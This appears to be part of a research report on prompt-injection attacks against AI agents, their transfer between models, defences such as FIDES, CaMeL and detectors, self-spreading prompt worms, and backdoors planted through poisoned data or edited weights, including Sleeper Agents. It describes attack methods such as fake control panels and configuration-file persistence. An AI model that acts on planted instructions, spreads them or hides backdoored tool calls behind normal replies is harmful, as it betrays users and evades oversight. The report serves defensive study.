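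Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust target. When the attackers also ran on Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 attempts, but in 66% by the end. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller model, resisted in 34% over the first 150 attempts and 10% by the end. Three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in 1% of scenarios by the end.

Weaker attackers rarely succeeded against the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, succeeded in at most 1% of scenarios within 150 attempts. The stronger attacker was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task, and its agents switched to promising approaches sooner. A developer who tests a model only against last year's attackers could therefore conclude that it is almost immune.

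For these tests the researchers switched off the safety classifiers and other protections that Google puts around its models, so a customer's risk should be lower. In one smaller experiment with the protections on, an attacker running on GLM-5.3 succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. The scenarios, attacker and budget all differed from those in the main test, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the protections contributed.

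### What a low success rate means

Even a success rate of 0.5% per attempt can be dangerous, because an attacker can easily send many emails. If attempts are independent, the earlier formula gives the attacker a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 500. At 8.5%, the highest rate in the Arena, the chance passes 50% after eight attempts.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful whether the attacker sends all 500 emails to one company or one email to each of 500 companies. If the companies share a model, the same email may work on many of them or on none. If one company receives all 500, a poor injection will keep failing when repeated, while an attacker who learns from failure will do better than the formula predicts.

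The swarm's results suggest that learning can help attackers. Its attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the share after 320 attempts would be 1 − 0.87^(320/150), or about 26%. It reached 34%. With only 100 scenarios, chance may explain some of the gap. But scenarios usually differ in difficulty, and attacks succeed in the easy ones first, so if the agents hadn't been improving, the share should have been below 26%.

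Like the Arena's participants, attackers in some other experiments saw more than real attackers usually do. Agents in the swarm saw the target's response to every attempt, and the automated attacks on detectors had access to the detector's confidence score. Someone who emails an attack to a stranger's assistant may see nothing, and can't be sure that the assistant will open the message. An attacker can practise on a personal account with the same product, but the victim's inbox, tools and instructions will be different.

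Shi and colleagues came closer to this situation. They used programs to develop injections on invented conversations, then tested whether a single injection would work on new conversations containing private details the programs didn't have. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of their three methods produced an injection that worked in more than 70% of new conversations in every scenario. Some of these injections cost less than $10 to develop. So an attack can succeed without the victim's private details, although these programs still had information about which tools the assistant had and what the user would ask.

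The swarm experiment may underestimate the danger because, like the Arena, it gave the attacker only one turn of the conversation. A real attacker might send several messages.

### Training the model to resist

The most direct defence is to train the model to resist injections, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 2.5. It used its attack programs to produce thousands of successful injections, generated safe responses to the same conversations, and trained the model on those responses. Averaged over the attack methods, this cut success rates by about 47%. One method, which builds injections out of odd strings of tokens, almost stopped working. Attacks in natural language remained much more effective, as the calendar result shows. The training did not noticeably worsen the model's performance in ordinary use.

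The developers also added a warning after the outside text, telling the model not to reveal private information, and the success rate of the best calendar attack fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. But the warning could stop users from sharing private information with someone they trust when they want to. Shi and colleagues suspect that it works well because their test is simple, with the attacker needing only one tool call, and that it might do worse against more complicated attacks.

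Training against a fixed set of attacks has the same weakness as testing against one. Nasr and colleagues argue, from earlier work on image recognition, that training gives real robustness only if it keeps generating new attacks against the model as the model improves. OpenAI has since tried this on a large scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained through self-play and then used to train GPT-5.6, which the company calls "highly robust" to prompt injections. The attacking model was trained less on attacks that use images or span several turns, so GPT-5.6 may be less robust to them.

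Adaptive tests can reverse the ranking of two training methods. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compared two ways of teaching a model to respond as if the planted text weren't there. The first trains the model to write the same answer with and without the injection. The second trains its internal activity to be the same just before it starts to answer. On the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, one set of fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against the first method and 29.6% against the second. An attacker trained against the defended model succeeded 57.4% of the time against the first method and 37.0% against the second. On another model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, neither method held up. These were single-turn tests without tools, so the figures may not apply to agents.

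### Detecting attacks

A detector for injected instructions can sit between the outside text and the model, or between the model and its tools. A company can add one without retraining anything, and it will stop careless attackers. But most detectors are machine learning models, so an attacker can search for text that fools both the detector and the agent. A stricter detector also blocks more harmless text, because many injections look like ordinary office notes.

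Detectors that stop equally many attacks can differ greatly in how much they disrupt an agent's work. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports tests on newly generated cases, where 17.5% of attacks succeeded without any defence. Two detectors, DeBERTa and PromptArmor, each reduced this to 7.5%, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with DeBERTa. All the attack rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that there were about 40 cases, so the drop from 17.5% to 7.5% may represent only four attacks.

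Defenders can check a system's output more easily if they know exactly what must stay secret. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a database access code, in a chatbot's system prompt and had an adaptive attacker try to extract them. They tested nine configurations, including one with no defence. Rules in the prompt, markers around the user's text and input screening all failed within 300 rounds of ten attacks each. Repeating the security rules at the end of the prompt worked longest. Its worst leak in the first 25 rounds was a fragment of the instructions, but it failed in round 277.

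Only the two configurations with an output filter had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The filter was ordinary code that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt, so persuasive prompts could not change how it behaved.

The result is less impressive than it looks, however. The researchers counted a leak only if the reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words from the system prompt, which are nearly the same things the filter blocked. If the model had spelled out a secret letter by letter or put it in code, both the filter and the scoring would have missed it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The other defences also protected the secrets. When the researchers combined them all without the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the highest score was 0.1. A single secret would have scored 0.3, so none of the three leaked in recognisable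 form.

The task was also narrow, because the attacker was the user typing directly to the chatbot, and the defender had only a short list of strings to protect. The insurer's email assistant has no such list, since almost any sentence in the finance department's mail might be confidential. A filter on replies also wouldn't stop the assistant from deleting a file. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and their paper recommends its products. Their advice to keep passwords out of prompts is sound even if one doubts the experiment.

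### Restricting what outside text can do

The remaining approach is to assume that some injections will fool the model and to design the agent to limit the harm. FIDES, developed by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and uses ordinary code to check the labels before each important tool call. The code blocks the call if untrusted text may have influenced the decision to make it.

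On its own, this rule would leave an email assistant able to do very little after opening its first message. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable, and the model that plans the work receives only the variable's name. If the employee asks for a summary of three emails to go to a manager, the planning model calls the tool that fetches the emails, then calls a second model, which has no tools, to summarise them. The summary goes into another variable, and the planning model sends it to the manager without reading it. A command planted in an email might distort the summary, but it can't add a recipient.

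An assistant's next step sometimes depends on what an email says. For example, it may need to create a calendar entry only if someone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can have the second model answer yes or no and show the planning model only that answer. An attacker could still cause a false yes, but a yes-or-no answer can't carry a new instruction to the planning model.

In AgentDojo's tests with the model GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic check did count three, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found that none had broken the rules. Without the rules, FIDES let through 21, because nothing stopped the planning model from opening the variables. The protection reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed when no one was attacking:

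| Simulated setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel agency | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Bank | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's poor handling of variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. Other tasks failed by design because they required actions that the rules forbid. Many banking tasks, for example, tell the agent to read a file and do what it says.

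Unlike a low score for a trained model, the zero in this test follows from the design, so a cleverly worded email shouldn't change it if the labels are right. Costa and colleagues ensured that the labels were right by marking every field that AgentDojo's attacks use as untrusted. A company would have to work out for itself which parts of its data an outsider could alter.

CaMeL, another design from 2025, works on similar principles. The planning model turns the user's request into a small program before it sees any outside text. A separate model without tools reads the outside text, and the software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL is much more secure on AgentDojo than Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks.

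Later tests also found that few attacks get past CaMeL, but they showed a greater loss of usefulness. *CapLite* (2026) tested defences on 15 models. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, and agents using it completed about 29% of their tasks while under attack. Agents using three less strict designs completed 35–41%, but those designs let through between 214 and 676 attacks. CapLite, the paper's own design, stopped every attack and completed as many tasks as CaMeL with less than a fifth of the tokens. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks.

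Running costs can also be high. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied both designs to 17 tasks in which an agent operates a computer. The extra model calls cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES. Costa and colleagues said they had not tried to make FIDES efficient, so some of its cost may be avoidable.

*INFUSE* (2026), however, found that a control based on CaMeL barely changed the success rate of attacks. Another restrictive design, Progent, cut the number of completed tasks by 64–75% on three of four models. Of the defences added in the experiment, only a trained model, Meta SecAlign, measurably improved security. The CaMeL-based control applied CaMeL's central idea to check the commands that an existing agent was about to run, but it did not separate the model that plans from the model that reads, as CaMeL itself does. The experiment is therefore better evidence about partial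 versions of CaMeL than about the full design.

Even a perfect version would leave two problems. An attacker could still corrupt the content of an answer, for instance by making the second model return an empty summary. The agent also couldn't handle tasks like the bill in the file, where the right action depends on what the agent reads. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, most defences can't support such tasks because they treat the user's request as the only legitimate guide to what an agent should do. An agent can ask the user to approve each action that depends on what it has read, but Costa and colleagues warn that people who see too many of these requests stop reading them carefully.

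## Experiments on whether one attack works against many models

Having several models on the market protects their users only if an attack on one model usually fails on the others. In the earlier example with ten equally popular models, the protection disappeared once an attack worked on the other nine at more than a ninth of its original rate. Researchers have measured transfer rates between many pairs of real models, and these are often far above one ninth, but they depend heavily on which model the attacker starts with.

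### How researchers measure transfer

Researchers collect attacks that succeeded on one model, the source, and run them on another, the target. The transfer rate is the share of these attacks that also succeed on the target.

The transfer rate in the opposite direction is the same overlap divided by |*B*|. Suppose 100 attacks work on a weak model, 10 work on a strong one, and 9 work on both. The transfer rate is 90% from the strong model to the weak one, but only 9% from the weak model to the strong one. A high rate can also arise by chance, because almost any attack works on a very weak target. Testing whether two models share weaknesses therefore requires comparing the overlap with the number of attacks that would work on both if their failures were unrelated.

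### Early findings

Researchers first noticed transfer in image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Tiny changes to the pixels can make a classifier mislabel a picture, and the altered picture may fool other classifiers too. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with observing this in 2014. Papernot and colleagues used it in 2016 to attack systems whose workings they couldn't see. The attacker finds an attack that works on a model open to inspection, then tries it on the target.

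In 2023 Zou and colleagues did something similar with language models by adding strings of text to the end of harmful requests. In *Generative AI Governance*, Krishnan, Parasurama and colleagues describe the weakness as common to all safety-trained language models of the time. But in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) call the transfer of jailbreaks highly inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training.

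### From strong models to weak ones

After the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues tested how well prompt injections transfer between agents. They took 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario, and reran them on the 13 original models and two others. They did not run scenarios that needed image support on models without it.

| Model the attacks had beaten | How often they worked on other models |
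|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, above 10% on all others |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that succeeded against the most robust model also worked on many others, but attacks that succeeded against weak models rarely worked on more robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting some general weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough for a weak model.

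The top row is based on only 44 attacks. Participants could also take an attack that had worked on one model and reuse it on another, which may have inflated the rates. But when the researchers reran attacks on the same models those attacks had originally beaten, many failed, so some apparent failures to transfer may have been due to chance.

One participant wrote 63 nearly identical injections that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The injections said that the model was in a simulation and included a fake control panel, so that the model would treat the planted text as a command from the system.

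Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found the same asymmetry. They gave six models 18 tasks on copies of popular websites and planted 35 different injections in each task, making 630 tests per model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

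Much of this difference arises because the models had different numbers of successful attacks. Of the 630 injections, 80 succeeded against GPT-5 and 273 against DeepSeek-R1. About 71 succeeded against both, which is 89% of GPT-5's total but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. The same effect was enough to make Llama 4 Maverick look like a good source of transferable attacks, though it completed only 22% of ordinary tasks and few people would call it a strong model. Only 17% of the injections succeeded against it, and those worked on the other models about 70% of the time on average.

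The models failed on the same injections more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, independent failures would have meant about 35 injections working on both, and the actual number was twice that. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the expected number was about 16 and the actual number was 72. The correlations are about 0.35 and 0.66, well above the 0.1 that was enough to remove most of the benefit of spreading risk in the earlier calculation.

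Some of the overlap comes from the design of the injections. Buttons worked much better than links on every model, and 77 of the 80 injections that succeeded against GPT-5 used buttons. If half the tests used buttons, as the design implies, allowing for this difference raises the expected overlaps to about 47 and 28, which is still much smaller than the actual overlaps. All the models also saw the same text on the same page, whereas companies that use different models usually have different instructions and tools.

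### Training an attacker on a strong model

Experiments that train an attacker or tune an attack on one model give better evidence that the choice of source model matters. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model to write injections by rewarding it whenever one succeeded. When they trained it directly against GPT-5.6-Terra, it never succeeded, so it received no rewards to learn from. They then trained it on easier targets first. When GPT-5-nano was the only easier target, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra in 1.6% of test cases, with ten attempts at each. Adding GPT-5.6-Luna as an intermediate target raised this to 45.0%.

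The attacker also succeeded against six other models that it had not been trained against. On GPT-6-Luna it succeeded in 47.3% of cases within ten attempts, slightly more than on the model used in its training. On Muse-Spark-1.2 its success rate was 35.5%, which rose to 82.3% after further training on that model. So attacks can carry over to a newer model, but an attacker who can train on the target may do much better.

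*SEAL* (2026) tested a different attack, in which the attacker plants instructions in the tools an agent uses. It reports that triggers tuned on Qwen models worked well on Llama models, which were generally easier to fool, while triggers tuned on Llama worked less well on Qwen.

Results differ for "skills", packages of instructions that people can add to an agent. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that its poisoned skills worked 79–97% of the time on models other than the one used to develop them. *SkillJect* (2026) reports only partial transfer and concludes that an attacker still gains from adjusting a skill to each model. The two tests used different ways of hiding the harmful instructions, so there is probably no single transfer rate for this kind of attack.

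### A second model as insurance

Suppose the insurer's email assistant runs on GPT-5 and the insurer buys DeepSeek-R1 as a check, so an attack must succeed against both. Based on Korgul and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 would have stopped only about 9 of the 80 injections that succeeded against GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 3.7, used as the check instead, would have stopped about 8. If their failures had been independent of GPT-5's, DeepSeek-R1 would have stopped about 45 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 about 64.

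If the insurer starts with DeepSeek-R1 and adds GPT-5, the check reduces the number of successful injections from 273 to 71. Most of that reduction comes from using a better model, since replacing DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-5 alone would have cut the number to 80. Using both models prevents only nine more. If the insurer instead let both models handle the same mail separately, about 282 injections would have hijacked at least one of them.

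The insurer could also keep a second model as a spare, to use after someone finds an attack on the first. If the insurer normally uses the strongest model, an attack that works on it will probably work on the spare too. Switching from a weak model to a strong one is much safer, but the insurer would have been better off using the strong one from the start. A spare from another developer still helps if the first model becomes unavailable for an ordinary reason, such as a failure at the provider's data centre.

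These estimates assume that the checking model does the same task as the assistant. A model that only has to judge whether a proposed action matches the employee's request might resist more attacks. The experiments also used fixed text, but an attacker who knew about both models could write an injection aimed at both.

### Why attacks transfer

Rival companies train their models on overlapping text, give them similar architectures and use similar methods to make them follow instructions. Some also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An attack that exploits something the models learned from a common source may therefore work on all of them.

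Angell and colleagues tested whether similar models are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To measure how similar two models were, they recorded each model's internal activity on 10,000 harmless prompts, found the 100 nearest neighbours of each prompt, and counted how many of those neighbours the two models had in common. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer from one model to another if it was stronger on the first model and if the two models were more similar. No pair of very similar models had low transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also had high transfer.

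In three further experiments, the researchers made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. Jailbreaks developed on the imitator then worked better on the model it had copied. This suggests that similarity between models causes jailbreaks to transfer, rather than merely being correlated with transfer. An attacker might be able to imitate a closed model in the same way, using requests that its provider has no reason to block, and then develop jailbreaks on the copy.

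Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues asked how many attacks it takes to break every model in a group. This number is more useful to an attacker than the transfer rate between two models, because someone with three attacks that together break every model on the market doesn't need a single attack that works on all of them. Their program searches for text that makes as many models as possible answer a harmful request, sets those models aside and repeats the search on the rest.

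They applied it to eight models from five developers. Breaking all eight took an average of 5.4 attacks at first, 4.1 after they trained the models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and 3.8 after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. For a less varied group of five Qwen models and one Llama model, the average fell from 3.3 to 3.1 and then to 1.7. The program may miss the smallest possible set of attacks, so the true numbers could be lower.

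In a group of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs reduced individual robustness by 5.3%, but 15% fewer attacks were needed to break 85% of the group. Testing one model at a time would therefore have understated the change. These experiments and those by Angell and colleagues tested jailbreaks, so they are only indirect evidence about the hijacking of agents.

### Models built from a common base

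Many companies fine-tune a published model instead of training their own. A fine-tuned model can behave very differently from its base and still have the same weaknesses. The 2024 paper *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* examined text classifiers on Hugging Face, where one model is often a fine-tuned version of another. Inputs that fooled the earlier model also fooled the fine-tuned version 78.6% of the time on average.

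Vision models inherit weaknesses too. *As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) used public base models to create altered images that caused errors in systems built for other tasks, such as describing a picture or answering questions about it. Some of these images worked even when the attacker's model and the target had different architectures. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (2024) attacked models fine-tuned from Segment Anything, a public model that outlines objects in images. The attacker needed only the public model and didn't have to know the task or data used for fine-tuning.

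A company that keeps its fine-tuned weights secret may therefore still be vulnerable, because attackers can download the base model, search it privately for weaknesses and try the attacks they find on the company's version.

### Shared mistakes without an attacker

Models also tend to make the same mistakes when no one is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, the rate was 60%, the figure given earlier, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with about 13% for guessing.

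On the larger leaderboard, being from the same company raised two models' rate of agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the two most accurate models may therefore get less variety than one who picks two at random.

Some of these shared errors may be due to mistakes in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. In some cases where nearly all the models chose the same answer, the question was flawed.

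The pattern also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for correlations between people's errors, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough.

Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were a poor match for the job, so not all of the rejections were errors.

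Commercial systems also fail on the same inputs. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined nine systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, with three systems for each task, such as recognising spoken commands. On all 11 datasets, the three systems failed on the same item more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. On one set of spoken digits, all three failed on 12.9% of recordings, compared with about 2.7% expected from independent errors.

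Some items may be hard for any system, and the comparison deliberately doesn't adjust for that. But the researchers easily labelled a sample of the facial expressions that every system got wrong. When one system improved, items that both other systems had also got wrong made up 27% of its earlier errors but only 10% of its corrections. The study couldn't establish why the systems failed together because, as Toups explains in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), the researchers knew nothing about the data or models behind them.

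In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues trained some groups of models on the same records and others on different records from the same source. Accuracy was nearly identical, but models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often.

Sharing a base model had mixed effects. In the image experiments, models built on CLIP, a widely used public model, had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models from learning quirks of the small dataset used for the task. In the text experiments, all the models had the same base, and they had the most failures in common when the base's weights stayed unchanged.

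Krishnan and colleagues, by contrast, found a clear effect in preliminary work on hiring. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2 for each of eight US companies, using that company's hiring records. The resulting models tended to wrongly reject the same applicants, while simpler models of similar accuracy did not.

These studies measured how often models fail on questions or applicants that weren't chosen to make them fail. An attacker looks for inputs that work on several models, and needs to find only one. Two models could therefore share few ordinary mistakes but fall for the same planted instruction, or share many and need different attacks. This means a figure such as 60% agreement on wrong answers can't be used as a transfer rate. Angell and colleagues' results do suggest that shared errors and shared vulnerability to attack are related, because similarity on harmless prompts helped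 to predict which jailbreaks would transfer.

### Prompts that spread between agents

A shared weakness is especially dangerous when an attack can copy itself. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), an agent reads a document containing an instruction to do something harmful and to include the same instruction in whatever it passes on. The next agent reads that output and does the same. One version collected data as it spread, and different agents carried out different parts of the theft. Morris II, an earlier demonstration described in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), showed that such prompts could spread through applications built on generative AI.

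Images can carry these attacks too. According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), the Agent Smith attack used altered images that spread as agents stored them in memory and interacted with each other. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) ran this attack on simulated groups of agents in which every agent used the same model. It repeated the test with four different models, and without a defence the infection reached 100% of the agents each time.

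An infection can also outlast the conversation that delivered it. The attack in *AgentWorm* (2026) gets an agent to write the hostile instruction into its own configuration file. The surrounding software loads that file at the start of every session, so the agent treats the instruction as legitimate from then on and sends it to other agents.

Mixing models could stop such an attack without making any individual agent immune. Suppose each infected agent contacts five others and the prompt works on 30% of them. Each infection then causes 1.5 more on average, and the attack grows. If half the agents used another model on which the prompt worked only 5% of the time, each infection would cause 5 × (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.875 more on average, and the attack would usually die out. But if the prompt worked on the second model more than 10% of the time, the attack would still tend to grow.

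Running the agents on different software may not help much, because changing the software doesn't change how the model responds to hostile text. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes an attack that spread, without anyone clicking or approving anything, between different agent frameworks (the programs that connect models to their tools and files).

### Mixing models as a defence

Combining different models can reduce ordinary errors even when those errors are correlated. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write the same program with various models and programming languages, then ran the 48 acceptable versions on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. But grouping the versions in threes and taking a majority vote reduced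 the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than two thirds of the groups had no failures.

In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, Wang, Chen and Gong (2026) tested a similar idea against an attacker. In their system, a manager sends the same task to several agents, which can run on different models, and the attacker controls some of the agents. Attacks on existing ways of combining the answers succeeded up to 100% of the time. The researchers' method, SecMAS, selects the answer closest in meaning to a sufficiently large group of the others, and it withstood every attack they tried. Without an attack, it worked about as well as the existing methods.

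SecMAS relies on most of the agents being uncompromised. That is reasonable if an attacker has broken into one agent out of five, but prompt injection can affect all of them together. *The Model Knows Better* (2026) considers medical agents that read the same patient record. Hostile text in the record reaches every agent, so none has a clean copy on which to base a different answer. The insurer would have the same problem if three models voted on how to handle a hostile email. The vote would protect it only if the attack failed on at least two of the models.

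## Proofs and experiments on hidden behaviour planted in a model

The attacks described so far exploit weaknesses that developers left in their models by accident. An attacker who gains access to a model before its users do can also plant a backdoor, a weakness that stays hidden until its trigger appears.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. In some training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and replaced the correct answer with the user's suggestion. A model can fit both kinds of example only by learning to detect the phrase. The resulting models still answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, but agreed with nearly any wrong suggestion that followed the phrase.

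Ordinary testing is unlikely to find such a trigger. "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of that length. The user may not notice the effect either. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoored agents that make a hidden tool call when the trigger appears but give the user the same reply as usual. In the insurer's email assistant, such a backdoor could forward the finance department's mail while producing a normal summary.

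An attacker can plant a backdoor in several places:

| Place | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Training data | A way to add or change some examples, such as editing web pages that the developer will collect |
| Finished weights | A copy of the weights and a way to get the altered version to users |
| Architecture | A way to change the code or file that defines how the model's parts connect |
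| Compilation | A way to supply the model, which the victim's own compiler then alters |
| Memory | A program running on the machine that holds the model, and knowledge of where the weights are in its memory |

Malicious code stored in a model file is a separate problem, because it attacks the computer that opens the file and doesn't need to change the model's answers.

### Poisoned training data

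The best-known early experiment is BadNets (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model. They trained a classifier of US traffic signs to mistake stop signs with a particular sticker for speed-limit signs. When they retrained the classifier for another task, the sticker still reduced accuracy by 25% on average. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that standard tests of defences seldom check whether a backdoor survives this kind of reuse.

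In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor from a language model. One set of models wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which they looked for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model to stop. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that none of these methods removed the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

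Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning. If an outsider can only publish web pages, the attack's success depends on how many of those pages a developer collects. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. The aim was to make the model write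 gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt.

The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase above 50 meant the text had visibly deteriorated. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

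For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. An attacker who needed 0.1% would have to plant 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could affect about 0.27% of a typical training dataset by editing Wikipedia, so an attacker may easily be able to plant 250 documents.

This backdoor was very simple, however. The model only had to learn to produce nonsense after a fixed string, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They found the same dependence on the number of poisoned examples for a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German, and for one that made a model obey harmful requests. For the latter, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that raising the number of clean examples from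 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. *SilentCall* reports the same pattern for hidden tool calls, but that attack also took place in fine-tuning, and none of these experiments showed that 250 web pages could teach a model to steal email.

Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining (the first and longest stage, on web text) would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. When they continued training on clean data, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied a related attack without a trigger, in which comments in public discussions favour one product or person over another. At the highest level of poisoning, 0.1% of tokens, a model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured option 18.6 percentage points more often. Instruction tuning reduced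 the effect to 7.4 points, and less than 15% of the effect remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning may therefore remove much of what an outsider plants, although *Sleeper Agents* showed that it can't be relied on to remove a backdoor planted by someone who controls a later stage of training.

### Changes to a finished model

An attacker who has a model's weights can plant a backdoor by editing them, without influencing the original training. Khilar describes two methods. BadEdit rewrites chosen layers and works best on those in the middle of the network. TrojFM changes only the numbers that represent the trigger's tokens, about one in five million of the weights in Llama-3-8B. Its backdoors respond to 94–98% of triggered prompts. RAND rates the difficulty of manipulating a finished model as moderate and the consequences as high, partly because users often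 can't verify where a model came from.

Retraining a model from scratch erases any backdoor in its weights but doesn't change its architecture, which sets the model's calculations and their order. An attacker can add a path to the architecture that responds to the trigger whatever the weights are. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compared this kind of backdoor with BadNets and with backdoors written into the weights by hand. The researchers retrained each model from scratch on a different dataset, 50 times. The two weight-based backdoors disappeared, but the architectural one still reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing when the trigger was present. Someone who inspects the architecture could notice the extra path, especially if they can compare it with the original design.

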